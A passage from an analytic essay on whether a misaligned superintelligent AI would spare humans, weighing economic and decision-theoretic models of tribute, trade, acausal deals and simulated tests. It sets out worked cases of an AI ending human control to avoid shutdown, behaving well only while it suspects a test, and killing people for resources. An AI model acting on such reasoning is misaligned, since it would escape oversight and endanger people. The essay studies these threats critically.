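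Both measures work less well as the system grows stronger. If it is certain to win, it has reason to cooperate only if cooperation is worth as much to it as victory. Simon Goldstein, quoted in The Debrief, expects conflict to become rational for AI systems once they control enough resources that their chance of success outweighs the advantage people get from designing them to be shut down.

Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, considered three ways in which greater intelligence might lead an AI system to treat people better. The system might find that treating people well served its other goals, it might have a lasting disposition to be benevolent, or it might value human welfare for its own sake. They argued that none of these is both sufficient and likely in a very intelligent system unless its designers deliberately bring it about.

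Benevolence that serves other goals depends on what other people can do in return. Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, reports a talk in which Fox traced it to their capacity to monitor, punish and reward. If a theft gains the thief 4 units and the penalty is 20, a 30 per cent chance of being caught deters him, because the expected penalty of 6 exceeds the gain. A cleverer thief, whom the same police would catch only 10 per cent of the time, faces an expected penalty of only 2, so he steals.

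LessWrong's *Benevolence*, an encyclopedia entry that Fox edited, concludes that benevolence has instrumental value for an AI system only while people are roughly equal to it in power. A much more intelligent system would not care about the rewards and punishments that people could deliver. People who start being kind for the sake of their reputation can end up valuing kindness itself, but the entry considers a similar change unlikely in a powerful AI system, because an agent that changes its goals usually becomes less likely to achieve its current ones. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) claims that people and AI systems would both gain more from cooperation than from dominance, but accepts that people could not enforce cooperation once AI systems had surpassed them.

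However, a self-interested agent can gain by sparing someone even when the two are not roughly equal in power. The settler is far more powerful than the islanders, who can neither watch nor punish him, but he still does better by taking tribute than by ruining them. They can still reward him, and a weaker party can keep this ability after losing the ability to watch or punish.

### Thompson's four cases

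In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Thompson (2026) argues for cautious optimism on this point. He grants that a superintelligent AI system would be far stronger than people, want resources and give human welfare no weight. His example is a system that wants to make paperclips and so needs zinc, which people own. He then asks how it would treat people as he removes their advantages one by one.

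While people can still punish the system, it chooses between buying zinc and stealing it, and they decide how to respond. They might fine it, limit its electricity and computing power, or cut off its internet access. It prefers unpunished theft to buying, and buying to punished theft. But people lose something by punishing it, so they will do it only if they would lose more by tolerating the theft. If they would lose 8 units from the theft and 5 from punishing it, the threat is credible and the system buys its zinc. If they would lose 9 from punishing it, they do nothing, and the system foresees this and steals. Thompson compares this to the way societies tolerate some crime because perfect enforcement would be too expensive.

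He then supposes that the system is too strong for any government to punish but has equally strong rivals nearby, each controlling its own area. If the local system takes everything, people will move part of their zinc production to a rival's territory and never bring it back. The local system can avoid this by "skimming", or taking a share small enough that people stay. The condition for skimming is the same as the settler's condition for taking tribute, except that *s* is low because some producers have left, not because the producers have no seed. The system never pays for its zinc, since skimming always brings it more than buying.

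Being able to leave protects people only if some rival system would take less from them. Thompson suggests that a rival might need less zinc or be more benevolent. But people gain nothing by moving from one greedy and impatient system to another, and they cannot move if no rival wants what they make. Thompson points out that leaving also fails if the systems collude.

Thompson next argues that a system without rivals can also have a reason for restraint. He draws on the economist Mancur Olson, who in 1993 contrasted a roving bandit with a stationary one. A roving bandit takes everything, because the next bandit will take whatever he leaves. A bandit who settles in one place and monopolizes theft there does better by taking a regular tax, because he will also get a share of next year's harvest. Olson called this an encompassing interest in the subjects' output. Thompson's monopolist has such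 an interest in everything people will ever produce, so it taxes them if it is patient enough. The threshold for patience is again the same as the settler's.

Thompson adds that a monopolist might even limit its own power. Rulers have sometimes accepted restrictions because their subjects invest more when they expect to keep part of the return. A system might likewise adopt a fixed tax schedule or a cap on its share, if people believed it would keep to the limit and produced enough extra zinc in response. By the same reasoning, a patient slave owner would feed, heal and educate slaves as far as this increased what he could extract from them in the long run. Thompson says that self-interest would protect against gratuitous cruelty but not against cruelty that raises output, such as threatening a diver's children to make her dive.

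Finally, Thompson imagines a system that has only one opportunity to take from people, perhaps because many systems have weak claims to the same zinc. It has no interest in next year's output, so it will steal any surplus people produce. They can avoid this by producing only enough to live on. The system cannot steal zinc that does not yet exist, but it can pay people in advance to make some. Suppose the zinc would be worth 10 to it on delivery, and it would get 7 by ignoring people and doing something else. It pays in advance if its discount factor over the delay is at least 0.7. People then deliver, because otherwise it would take what little they have. Thompson adapts this case from the economist Peter Leeson's work on banditry in west central Africa shortly before colonial rule.

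Under the payoffs Thompson assigns, people who trade on credit do better than a monopolist's subjects, although he describes trading on credit as the bleakest of the four situations. This result depends on the choices he gives the system, which can steal from people, trade with them or ignore them, but cannot threaten to hurt them unless they produce more. Schelling's distinction between taking something and making someone give it matters here because a strong agent can often do both. The result also requires that the system lose nothing by leaving people where they are. The settler would lose something, because the islanders' gardens cover the ground he wants.

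Thompson concludes that the worst outcome, in which the system takes everything, requires three conditions to hold at once:

1. People cannot credibly punish the system.
2. They have nowhere else to go.
3. The system is short-sighted.

Thompson expects the third condition to fail. Unlike a person, a digital system has no natural lifespan and can survive through backup copies, so most of its existence lies in the future. He therefore warns against a proposal by some AI safety researchers to build systems that care only about the near term, which the researchers hope would give the systems less reason to seek power or resist being switched off. He thinks a short-sighted system that became powerful anyway would take resources in especially harmful ways.

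### When patience favours conflict

One model supports the researchers who want short-sighted systems. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) considers an agent that earns the same reward in every period while it is running, but that people may switch off. The agent can accept this risk, or it can take a one-time loss to end people's control permanently. Saklakov assumes that the attempt always succeeds.

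Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance in each period that people will switch the agent off, and that its discount factor is 0.99. Staying under their control is worth about 50 periods' reward to the agent, and taking control is worth 99 periods' reward minus the cost of doing so. The agent gains by taking control unless the cost is more than about 49 periods' reward. A less patient agent, with a discount factor below about 0.91, leaves people in control even if the only cost is the reward it misses during the takeover.

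Saklakov argues that if a powerful agent loses nothing by attacking people, and both sides know this, no stable peace is possible, because people will try to shut the agent down before it can attack. Peace can last if the agent would lose by fighting, as an aligned agent would, since it would count harm to people as a very large loss.

Thompson and Saklakov reach opposite conclusions about patience because they leave out different things. Thompson's monopolist wants what people produce and has nothing to fear from them. Saklakov's agent fears people and gets nothing from them that it would lose by taking control. A patient agent prefers whatever brings it more in the long run, which may be a productive population or the absence of a dangerous one. So patience alone doesn't imply that an agent will spare anyone.

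### When something else can do the work

All of Thompson's cases after the first depend on people producing something that the system wants and cannot get more easily without them. Thompson assumes that if they flee, stop working or produce only for themselves, the system will be worse off without their zinc. The cases do not give the system the option of replacing them.

We can add that option to the island example, though the extension and its figures are not Thompson's. Suppose the settler acquires machines that can farm the islanders' land without them and bring him 7 units a year, while tribute brings him 6, so that *s* now exceeds *T* in the formula. If the machines cost nothing, he should clear the land whatever his discount factor, since he gets 10 units instead of 6 in the first year and 7 instead of 6 in every later year.

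Machines usually do cost something. Suppose these cost 15 units, paid in the first year, so that he ends that year 5 units down even after seizing the harvest. How much each option is worth to him now depends on how patient he is.

| Discount factor | Raid the islanders | Take tribute | Clear the land for machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10.5 | 7.5 | −3.25 |
| 0.9 | 28 | 60 | 58 |
| 0.95 | 48 | 120 | 128 |

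An impatient settler raids, a fairly patient one takes tribute, and a very patient one clears the land. The settler switches from tribute to clearance at a discount factor of 11/12, or about 0.92. Greater patience helps the islanders as long as their labour is the best long-term use of the land, and harms them otherwise.

If the settler fears the islanders, he may gain by replacing them with machines even when the machines produce less than the tribute. Suppose his discount factor is 0.99 and there is a 1 per cent chance each year that the islanders will kill him in his sleep. This risk reduces the value to him of a tribute of 6 units a year from 600 units to about 302. If he instead seizes the harvest and drives the islanders out, which ends the risk, and then relies on free machines that yield only 3 units a year, half the tribute, he gets 307.

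So disaster can happen even when Thompson's three conditions are not all met. A far-sighted system that nobody can punish may also destroy people if something else would use their land, energy or materials more profitably. How replaceable people are in this way is a separate question from how strong the system is, and Mohseni models the two separately, with the AI's independence from people running from 0 to 1.

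Thompson briefly discusses a self-sufficient system that has no use for human inputs. He thinks it would have little reason to steal but might do great damage as a side effect of its other activities, as a polluting factory does. People might then bribe it to be more careful, and the greater the damage, the more they would be willing to pay. But a bribe has to be something the system wants. If it can already get everything it wants for less than people charge, their willingness to pay doesn't help them.

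### Comparative advantage and the cost of living

Thompson thinks human output will stay valuable because of comparative advantage, an idea economists usually trace to David Ricardo. Someone who is worse at everything can still have something to trade, because a more capable partner has better uses for its time.

Suppose an AI system can produce either 100 engineering designs or 50 kilos of zinc in a day, and a person can produce either 1 design or 2 kilos of zinc. The system is better at both, but it gives up 2 designs for each kilo of zinc it makes, while the person gives up only half a design. Both therefore gain if they trade one design for one kilo, however large the difference in ability. The system gives up 1 design per kilo instead of 2, and the person, by making 2 kilos and trading both, ends the day with 2 designs instead of 1.

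Noah Smith hopes human work will be well paid because, while the supply of AI is limited, using it for one task means not using it for another. People will therefore keep the tasks that would take AI away from more valuable uses.

The theorem of comparative advantage does not show that people can live on what they earn. In the example, the AI system would never pay more than 4 designs for the 2 kilos of zinc a person makes in a day, because it could make the zinc itself by giving up 4 designs. Suppose that the land and energy needed to feed a person for a day could instead power computers that make 5 designs. The most that anyone will pay the person is then less than the price of his food, so he starves even though he still has a comparative advantage in zinc. Something like this happened to working horses once engines became cheap. A person who owned enough land could live on the rent, but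 only if the AI systems respected his title to it.

The ceiling on wages also falls if people or AI systems can build more AI. Suppose running another copy of the system costs the equivalent of 1 design a day, and the copy makes 50 kilos of zinc in that time. The 2 kilos a person makes in a day are then worth 0.04 designs instead of 4. Smith's critics often make this point, since companies are adding computing power as fast as they can.

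Smith can reply that something will always limit the amount of AI. How people fare depends greatly on what that limit is. If it is a shortage of some specialised part that people have no other use for, human wages may stay high without making food more expensive. If it is energy or land, the shortage that keeps AI scarce will also raise the price of what people need to live. Smith allows for this by making an exception for energy.

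There is a further problem even if wages are high. Ricardo's argument shows that both sides can do at least as well by trading as by leaving each other alone, but it does not compare trading with robbing the other party or clearing him off his land. The islanders may have a comparative advantage in growing yams, and the settler may gain by buying from them, but he may gain still more by taking the gardens. To show that he will choose trade, one would have to show that it beats every other option open to him. Comparative advantage can therefore support Thompson's assumption that people will have some output worth taxing, but it cannot establish that their output is worth more to the system than whatever else could occupy the same space.

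### The comparison with ants

People who doubt that a superintelligent system would trade with us often say that we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) argues that this comparison misidentifies the obstacle to trade. Ants have plenty to offer. They could clean inside pipes, chase other insects off crops, carry glue into small cracks or leave our kitchens when asked. We could not get most of these services by force, because killing ants gives us only their dirt and a few crumbs.

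Grace estimates what some of this work might be worth. A million ants eat about 2 kilos of food a day. That much sugar would cost around $3, and she allows $5 to attract them away from foraging. She calculates that a colony can move about 70 grams a day, based on how long meat ants take to strip a small carcass, and guesses that the crumbs on a small cafeteria's floor weigh less than 50 grams. So the colony could keep the floor clean for $5 a day, while human cleaners in the United States charge about $35 an hour. Grace makes clear that these are rough guesses, but they don't have to be accurate to show that both sides could gain.

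Grace argues that we don't trade with ants because we cannot tell them what we want or what we would give in return. They may also lack the memory and stable identity to keep a promise for five minutes. AI systems, by contrast, can already talk to us. Grace thinks a much more intelligent system could still bargain with us, because even a very crude bargain can be useful. It would be enough for ants to understand that leaving the house would get them a plate of honey in the garden, or just save them from poison.

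The honey example shows that even a creature without skills can sometimes offer something, since it can get out of the way and save others the trouble of killing it. The islanders can offer this too. If driving them off the flat ground would use up some of the settler's powder, he might pay them a little to move. They would lose their gardens but survive, if they could live elsewhere on the island.

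Grace has a good reply to the claim that a great difference in power rules out trade, but she is less confident that people will still have something to sell. Ants can do many things that we can't, and she accepts that people may at some point be less useful to AI systems than ants could be to us. A cafeteria owner who would pay a colony $5 a day to sweep the floor would stop if she could buy a robot that did it for $1, however well she and the ants understood each other. Part of Grace's hope is that AI systems might become very powerful well before they can do everything that people do, and that people might keep a number of niche uses until they can.

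## Can observers, stronger agents or uncertainty replace dependence?

An agent that can replace the weak with machines may still have selfish reasons to spare them. Other parties may refuse to deal with it after seeing it harm them, or it may later meet a stronger agent. Someone may have staged the situation to test it. Its own choice may also be evidence of how similar agents will choose.

### Reputation with third parties

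Suppose that a ship is coming to the island after all. It belongs to a trading company that will offer the settler a partnership worth 40 units, unless its officers learn that he has killed the islanders and hold it against him. Clearing the gardens would bring him 7 units. If he thinks there is an even chance that the officers will find out, and an even chance that they will hold it against him if they do, his expected loss is 40 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10 units, so he leaves the islanders alone. If he can cut the chance of discovery to 10 per cent, which he might do by leaving no survivors to tell the officers, the expected loss falls to 2 units and he goes ahead.

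The officers need not want anything from the islanders, unlike the rival powers in Thompson's model, which compete for what people produce. But the settler must want something from the officers or fear them. Hobbes's reply to the Foole has the same limit, because an agent with a reputation to protect still depends on its observers. If it becomes powerful enough that it no longer depends on them or its victims, it loses this reason to avoid harm.

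*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that a superintelligence would have no practical reason to keep its word to people, because they could not punish it for breaking its word. This is a good argument if only people could respond. But another AI system of similar strength might see how the first one treats people and refuse to cooperate with it, so the conclusion also requires that no such system exists or that none would care.

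An observer might care how an agent treats others because that is evidence of how the agent would treat the observer. But harm to the powerless shows how the agent treats the powerless, which should worry the observer only if it might one day be at the agent's mercy. A man who robs only people who cannot hit back, for example, may keep every contract with a company that owns warships.

Observers may also care about the victims. Cannon reports that Fox used horses to illustrate how little protection beings get when they cannot punish or reward, and replies that Fox overlooked the growing influence of the animal rights movement. An owner who does not care about his horse may well treat it better if his customers do, but the horse's protection then still depends on someone caring about it.

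Observers may not side with the weak. The Athenian envoys at Melos thought their subjects would see leniency as weakness. If the settler's visitors are slavers, they may think less of him for leaving several hundred people on the beach.

### Treating inferiors as one hopes superiors will

Even an agent without equals might worry about meeting a superior. A rule based on this thought is often named after the statistician I. J. Good. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, calls it Good's "Meta-Golden Rule" and paraphrases it as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors."

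The wording is therefore Vinge's, and he could not find Good's. In a note to his source list, which *Bibliography of the Singularity* (2010) reproduces, he asks readers for help because he clearly remembered hearing about the rule sometime in the 1960s but did not know where Good had stated it. He lists Good's 1965 paper on ultraintelligent machines separately, so he evidently did not take that to be the source. The rule does not appear in Good's earlier essay *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) either. In that essay, Good hoped for a single great machine under United Nations control and expected an American and a Russian machine to join together instead of fighting, but he did not discuss how the machines should treat weaker beings. Good also published two pieces on life beyond the Earth in 1964 and 1965, and the rule may come from one of them, but for now the attribution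 rests on Vinge's memory.

Vinge's note points to a related idea, the "metalaw" of the lawyer Andrew Haley. Time magazine reported that Haley told an astronautical congress in Rome that the golden rule might fail with other kinds of intelligent being, and that people should treat such beings as those beings desire to be treated. Haley's rule can conflict with Good's. A machine that wants only paperclips would want its superiors to give it paperclips. If it then gave people paperclips they did not want, it would be following Good's rule, read literally, but breaking Haley's.

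Vinge admits that most of his friends did not believe in Good's rule, because it is so hard to say what anyone gains by following it. Suppose, for example, A has people in its power, B has A in its power, and C has B in its power. A will spare people if it expects B to punish it for harming them. But punishing A takes effort, and a selfish B will make that effort only if C would punish B for failing to. C knows it has no superior, so it has no such reason to punish B. B therefore has no reason to punish A, and A has no reason to spare people.

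The chain holds if one of the stronger agents cares about the people at the bottom, or if no agent can be sure that it is at the top. B might also copy how A treated people and treat A the same way, without meaning to punish it. But B would need some reason to copy A. If B would destroy A for its energy anyway, A gains nothing by having been kind.

One possible reason is that powerful agents share norms. In the draft manuscript *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) argues that there is probably a "cosmic host", one or more beings whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. The host might consist of advanced civilisations in a very large universe, the operators of a simulation we live in, gods, or superintelligences that people have yet to build. Its members might share norms because advanced minds converge on similar values or because they bargain with one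 another.

Such a host could influence agents in places it cannot reach. It might control other regions that an agent cares about, and make what happens there depend on how it predicts the agent will act. It might also meet the agent later. Bostrom concludes that we can have prudential as well as moral reasons to respect the host's norms, and that people should build a superintelligence that is a good cosmic citizen. He expects superintelligences to comply insofar as their reasons are prudential, but thinks that where the reasons are moral, compliance may depend on whether a superintelligence has moral motives, which a purely selfish one lacks.

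Bostrom is not trying to show that a powerful AI system would spare people, and it is far from obvious that the host would want it to. He mentions several ways cosmic norms might weigh interests, such as one vote per person, one vote per joule of free energy, or more votes for more powerful civilisations. People would do badly under the last two. He also imagines a host made up mostly of AI systems that were misaligned with their makers and all ended up with the same goal. Such a host might well prefer the next AI system to be misaligned too.

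*What can we say about the cosmic host* objects that Bostrom's idea relies on poorly grounded assumptions about what advanced AI systems would want, how rational and expansionist aliens would be, and whether such different minds would think alike. This objection weakens claims about what powerful beings want more than the claim that they exist somewhere, which a large enough universe makes likely. A selfish agent needs to know what they want before it can act on their wishes.

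### Doubt about whether the power is real

The settler might wonder whether the navy has staged the situation and hidden marines inland to see if he is fit to govern a province. An AI system that finds it can escape its developers' control might similarly suspect that they are testing it.

Even a small chance of being punished for harming the weak can give an agent reason to spare them, if it loses little by doing so. Suppose that sparing them loses the agent 0.001 of everything it could otherwise get, and that there is a 1 per cent chance that someone will judge its conduct and, if it has harmed the weak, take away half of its payoff. The expected loss from harming them is then 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.005, five times the loss from sparing them. The agent does better by sparing them as long as the chance of such a judge is above 0.2 per cent.

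The calculation changes if other judges are possible. Someone might be testing whether the agent is ruthless enough to take everything, and might halve its payoff if it is not. If the agent gives this a probability of 0.9 per cent, its expected loss from sparing the weak is 0.001 + 0.009 × 0.5, or 0.0055, which is more than the 0.005 it expects to lose by harming them. With these numbers, sparing them is better only if the kind judge is more likely than the ruthless one by over 0.2 percentage points. Pascal's wager faces the same problem, since there might be gods who punish belief as well as one who rewards it.

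The two hypotheses are not always equally plausible. Developers who test an AI system for safety presumably want it to behave well, so a system that suspects a test can guess fairly well what they are looking for. But this gives it a reason to behave well only if it thinks people might still be able to switch it off or retrain it. A system that had spent a century building factories on other planets could be fairly sure that it was not in a laboratory. Bostrom points out more generally that some prudential reasons rest on kinds of uncertainty that may not last.

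Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, tries to get around this problem. He proposes that if people build an aligned superintelligence and spread through space, they should use some of their resources to simulate many societies on the verge of building advanced AI. When an unaligned AI system takes over in one of these simulations, the people running it watch what the system does. If it commits to leaving people free on Earth for at least a billion years, they give it ten planets in the real universe. If it harms people, the best it can expect is a server to run on. An AI system that has really taken over will not be able to tell whether it is in one of the simulations.

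A system that wants as many paperclips as possible would value planets in proportion to their number. If *p* is the probability it assigns to being in such a simulation, then by sparing people it gains ten planets with probability *p* and loses one planet, the Earth, with probability 1 − *p*. It gains on average if 10*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means that *p* must be above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. If the offer were 1,000 planets, a probability of about 0.1 per cent would be enough. Matolcsi points out that the simulators can offer more planets, and can also raise *p* by running more simulations.

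Matolcsi deals with temporary doubt by setting a deadline. The AI system has to bind itself before it becomes clever enough to find out whether its world is real, and it forfeits the reward if it starts investigating first. It may later become convinced that its world is real, but by then it will have changed its own goals. Matolcsi concedes that this may be hard, because a system that wants to bind its successors reliably must more or less solve the alignment problem for itself.

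Matolcsi also answers several objections by the AI researcher Nate Soares:

- Soares suspects that people's success or failure is already largely settled. If success would have taken 75 coin flips all landing the other way, the lucky survivors would be so rare that they could hardly buy one star for everyone else. Matolcsi replies that what counts is how often civilisations roughly like ours succeed, and not how likely ours is to succeed from here.
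- Soares also expects successful people to find better uses for their planets. Matolcsi answers that a small minority could pay, and says he intends to be part of it.
- Soares sees no particular reason to think that simulators would reward kindness to humans. Matolcsi thinks people's descendants would have at least as much reason to simulate this period as an unaligned AI system would.

The last reply may not be enough. Matolcsi allows that an AI system might become radically uncertain about who could be simulating it, and then do whatever it was going to do anyway. He also describes a system that wants above all to survive, and so might conquer the universe, run simulations of its own youth and give every copy of itself eternal life. He does not know how to reason about this strategy. That is awkward for his proposal, because a young system that expected its older self to do this would have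 another possible simulator to please. The proposal does have an advantage over a vague fear of judges, because people have published a specific promise, which makes one kind of simulator easier to take seriously than the rest.

### Choices as evidence

Matolcsi considers his proposal a form of acausal trade, in which parties who can never affect each other both benefit because each acts on what it expects of the other. Some philosophers and computer scientists think agents can cooperate in this way without simulations or rewards if they reason alike. In the 1980s the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that two people facing the same dilemma should expect to reach the same conclusion, and so should choose the option that is best if both choose it, an idea he called superrationality. In 2017 Caspar Oesterheld extended it to agents in distant parts of the universe, who would each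 give some weight to what the others value.

We can apply this reasoning to Gauthier's harvest problem, in which each farmer gets 2 if both help and 1 if neither does. If only one helps, he gets 0 and the other gets 3. Suppose a farmer thinks that, whatever he does, his neighbour will do the same with probability *c*. He then expects 2*c* if he helps and *c* + 3(1 − *c*), or 3 − 2*c*, if he does not. He expects more from helping if *c* is greater than 0.75.

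A farmer who accepts causal decision theory will reject this calculation, because on that theory he should compare only the effects of his acts. His choice may be evidence about his neighbour, but it does not affect what the neighbour does, so he should stay at home. Philosophers still disagree about which theory is right, so the argument cannot show that every rational agent will cooperate, and an AI system might follow either one.

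It is also unclear how the weak would benefit. The settler's choice is evidence about what settlers on other islands will do, not about the islanders, who are not deciding whether to spare anyone. If he leaves the gardens alone, he may have reason to think the other settlers will too, but he gains nothing from that unless he cares about what happens on their islands. Likewise, two distant AI systems that want only paperclips have no reason to agree to spare the species in their power. They would have a reason if another agent who reasons as they do wanted those species to survive.

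The agent might also end up in the power of a stronger agent that reasons as it does. Suppose it puts the chance of this at 10 per cent, and that it would lose 1 unit of value by sparing the weak and gain 100 by being spared. Sparing the weak is then worthwhile if, by the agent's own estimate, doing so raises the probability that the stronger agent would spare it by more than 10 percentage points. This would give the agent a reason to follow Good's rule even if nobody punishes or copies anyone.

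However, the stronger agent may already know that it has no superior. It then faces a different decision from the weaker agent, whose choice is less evidence of what the stronger agent will do. To keep the two choices linked, the stronger agent would have to follow the policy it would have wanted before it learned its rank. Bostrom compares the prudential reasons that uncertainty creates to those of people behind a veil of ignorance. But Rawls used his veil to work out what is just, and a selfish agent that already knows its position needs another reason to act as if it did not.

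### Survival or decent treatment

Good's rule requires an agent to treat weaker beings decently, at least if it would want the same from its own superiors. But an agent's own wishes may be a poor guide to what is good for others. A digital system might not mind being stored as a file that could be run again later, and might think it had done well by people if it kept records of their brains. Cooperation between similar agents gives the weak only as much as some participant wants for them. Reputation and tests give them only as much as the observer demands and can check. For example, a visitor who wants to study the islanders' language may be content if the settler keeps a dozen islanders on a rock offshore.

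Matolcsi asks for much more than survival. He would give the full ten planets for leaving people alone on Earth, free to raise children and run their own affairs. He would reduce that number in proportion to how many people were killed, and add up to ten planets for improvements that people do not really object to. But he would still give two planets if a system permanently left only some people alive and free, or killed everyone's body but ran conscious copies of their minds.

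An AI system could do better by taking the smaller reward. Suppose that it gives up one planet, as before, if it leaves the Earth to everyone, and a hundredth of a planet if it keeps a small free colony. If it thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it is in one of Matolcsi's simulations, it expects to gain 0.1 of a planet by sparing everyone and about 0.19 by keeping only the colony. At 20 per cent, it expects to gain 1.2 planets by sparing everyone and about 0.39 by keeping only the colony, so it spares everyone. If it puts the chance between about 0.5 and 11 per cent, it does best by saving a few people and letting the rest die.

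Even a system that would prefer to receive all ten planets might kill a great many people before it could claim them. Matolcsi accepts that a system racing to take over before its rivals might use weapons of mass destruction, because it would care much less about losing a few of those planets than about improving its chance at the rest of the universe.

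## Does an agent that needs nothing from the weak also have less reason to harm them?

According to premise 3 of the dependence argument, the strong gain by harming weaker parties who have no leverage. But much of the harm that strong people have done to weak ones was meant to get work out of them. Once the pearl-hunting settler has his diving machine, he has no reason to threaten the divers.

### No use and no danger

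Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, extended this thought to killing and theft in online debates in 2024. He argued that if people become very weak compared with AI systems, they will be easy to kill, but there will be almost no point in killing them because they will not be a threat. Similarly, Jeff Bezos has no reason to steal from a minimum-wage worker to protect his position. AI systems could become far richer than people by selling their labour, without overthrowing anyone. A takeover might fail, and the more allies the plotters need, the more likely someone is to expose them. Barnett also expects AI systems to uphold property rights because they need protection from one another. This last argument concerns law and depends on there being many such systems.

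Barnett's argument works best against two motives for harm. An agent has no reason to enslave anyone if it needs no labour, or to strike first if nobody can hurt it. The argument is weaker against a third motive, taking what the weak have. Bezos's restraint doesn't settle the matter, because it is hard to tell how much of it comes from having so little to gain and how much from the police, his reputation or his scruples. One of Barnett's critics replied that AI systems able to take over together could divide everything among themselves, and that the raw material in cities might be worth more to them than human labour. Barnett answered that he saw no reason to expect all AI systems to form one bloc against all people, but he accepted that his argument might not cover an agent vastly stronger than the rest of the world combined.

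He also relies on the view, common among social scientists, that war is so wasteful that rational parties can usually find a deal they both prefer. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies a bargaining model of war to this claim, in which parties who would both gain from a deal may still fight because they misjudge each other's strength or cannot make credible promises. The paper argues that both problems are especially likely between people and AI systems, partly because people struggle to measure what the systems can do and to interpret how they work. A system that grows stronger every month might also offer terms today that it would have no reason to keep next year.

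### Bees, jellyfish and plankton

In *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?*, the legal scholar Brennan-Marquez draws on biology to reach a conclusion like Barnett's. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) He argues that powerful agents with conflicting goals usually settle into one of three relationships: mutual benefit, avoidance or indifference.

Brennan-Marquez's main example of mutual benefit is bees. People have gained the power to wipe them out, but have reason to protect them because bees pollinate crops. In Ethiopia, wolves wander among gelada monkeys without eating the young, apparently because the monkeys help them find rodents. These cases are weak evidence about an agent that needs nothing from the weak, because the bees and monkeys are safe only as long as they are useful. Brennan-Marquez also counts some kinds of domestication as mutual benefit, and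 thinks that an AI system might in some measure "farm" people. That would be peaceful, but many people would consider it a harm.

A powerful agent may be able to avoid weaker beings instead of harming them. People could probably exterminate jellyfish if they made it a priority, but it is easier for a diver to swim away. Even if divers had a device that killed whole schools at once, they might use it only on the few jellyfish in their way. Brennan-Marquez concludes that greater ability makes it easier both to eliminate a nuisance and to avoid it, so we cannot predict from ability alone which an agent will choose.

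This is a good reply to anyone who infers that an AI system will kill people because it can. But it leaves out what the agent could do with the space the weak occupy. A diver wants to pass through the water, not build on it. He also has no use for what jellyfish are made of, but he might if he were more capable. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares suggests that one big reason people haven't taken cows apart for raw materials is that we don't yet know how to turn those materials into anything more useful to us than a cow.

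People are indifferent to plankton and mostly ignore them, and an AI system absorbed in making its own kind of art or mastering Go might ignore us. But Brennan-Marquez admits that indifference can be disastrous. People have destroyed many rainforest species without having anything against them, and an AI system that wanted to turn the Earth into a perfect sphere would do the same to us.

He still expects a peaceful outcome, because catastrophes make up only a small share of the relationships between species. But that share is small partly because the count includes many sea creatures that people never meet. We are more like the animals whose habitat people wanted for farms and cities, because we live among the power stations, mines and computers that an AI system would start out with.

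### Land, energy and materials

The usual reason to expect a conflict over resources is instrumental convergence. Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) lists five means that would help with a wide range of final goals, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue: self-preservation, keeping their present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

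Bostrom thought that an AI system with a modest goal and no rivals to impress could still have reason to keep gathering resources, whereas people often stop once they are comfortable. With mature technology, an agent could turn matter and energy to almost any purpose, including more computing power, spare copies of itself and stronger defences. Gathering them would also take little effort, because a single self-copying space probe could start to colonise a large part of the universe. So even resources of slight use could be worth collecting. An agent that wanted just 32 paperclips might go on acquiring materials to check repeatedly that it had made 32, if it had nothing better to do and lost nothing by checking.

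Bostrom qualified this argument. An agent without the technology to gather resources easily might not try, and one that started late might find that others had already taken everything. He also thought that the possibility of other powerful agents complicated the argument in ways nobody yet understood. But he concluded that people might be a threat to such an agent and were certainly physical resources.

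Soares argues that an agent that can easily travel through space may still harm people, even though it hardly needs the Earth, because it can use the Earth as well as the rest of the galaxy. The energy in living things is tiny compared with the Sun's, but an indifferent agent will take it anyway if it yields more energy than collecting it uses. And if the agent surrounds the Sun with solar collectors, the Earth freezes whether or not the agent has any use for what lives there.

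The frozen Earth is an example of harm as a side effect. Suppose the settler dams a stream to drive a mill, and the gardens below it dry up. He doesn't want the gardens or bear the islanders any ill will. But sparing the gardens would mean building the mill somewhere less convenient, and he has no reason to do that. So an agent with no reason to harm the weak may still harm them, because it has no reason to be careful.

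### Why a large total does not protect a small part

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2024 that the size of the solar system is no reason to expect superintelligent systems to leave the Earth alone. He was responding to some people who want to speed up AI development and who claim that it is. The Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so an AI system that left a gap in its solar collectors for the Earth would lose only that fraction of the light. Yudkowsky compared this to $77 out of the businessman Bernard Arnault's fortune of roughly $170 billion, and noted that Arnault does not give $77 to everyone who asks.

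In Yudkowsky's analogy, Arnault could easily spend $77 on an expensive biscuit if he wanted one, but his wealth doesn't make him want it. Similarly, the solar system is so large that sparing people would take few of its resources, but its size gives an indifferent agent no reason to spare them. Yudkowsky adds that an AI system that did want people to live would not need a large solar system. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would keep everyone alive, which is only a fraction of the sunlight that falls on the Earth.

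In a reply to Soares, the AI researcher Paul Christiano drew a different conclusion from the small numbers. He guessed that an AI system would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing people. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people would readily spend more than that to respect gods they don't believe in or to treat fictional characters well. Christiano argued that even a very slight preference about people's survival would therefore outweigh the gain from killing them. That preference might also be against their survival, since a system could slightly dislike people.

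Christiano and Yudkowsky can both be right. Yudkowsky describes an agent that does not care about the weak at all, so it would harm them for any net gain. Christiano doubts that real systems would be completely indifferent. How much they would have to care is a further question, but the exchange shows that how little an agent would lose by sparing the weak matters only if it has some reason to spare them.

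Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people closer to 50 per cent than to 1 or 99 per cent. He thought some causes, such as a war between AI systems, were more likely than simple indifference. In such a war, taking resources from people a few days sooner might decide which system wins, even though it would add almost nothing to what AI systems as a whole will ever own.

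### Fear of a rival

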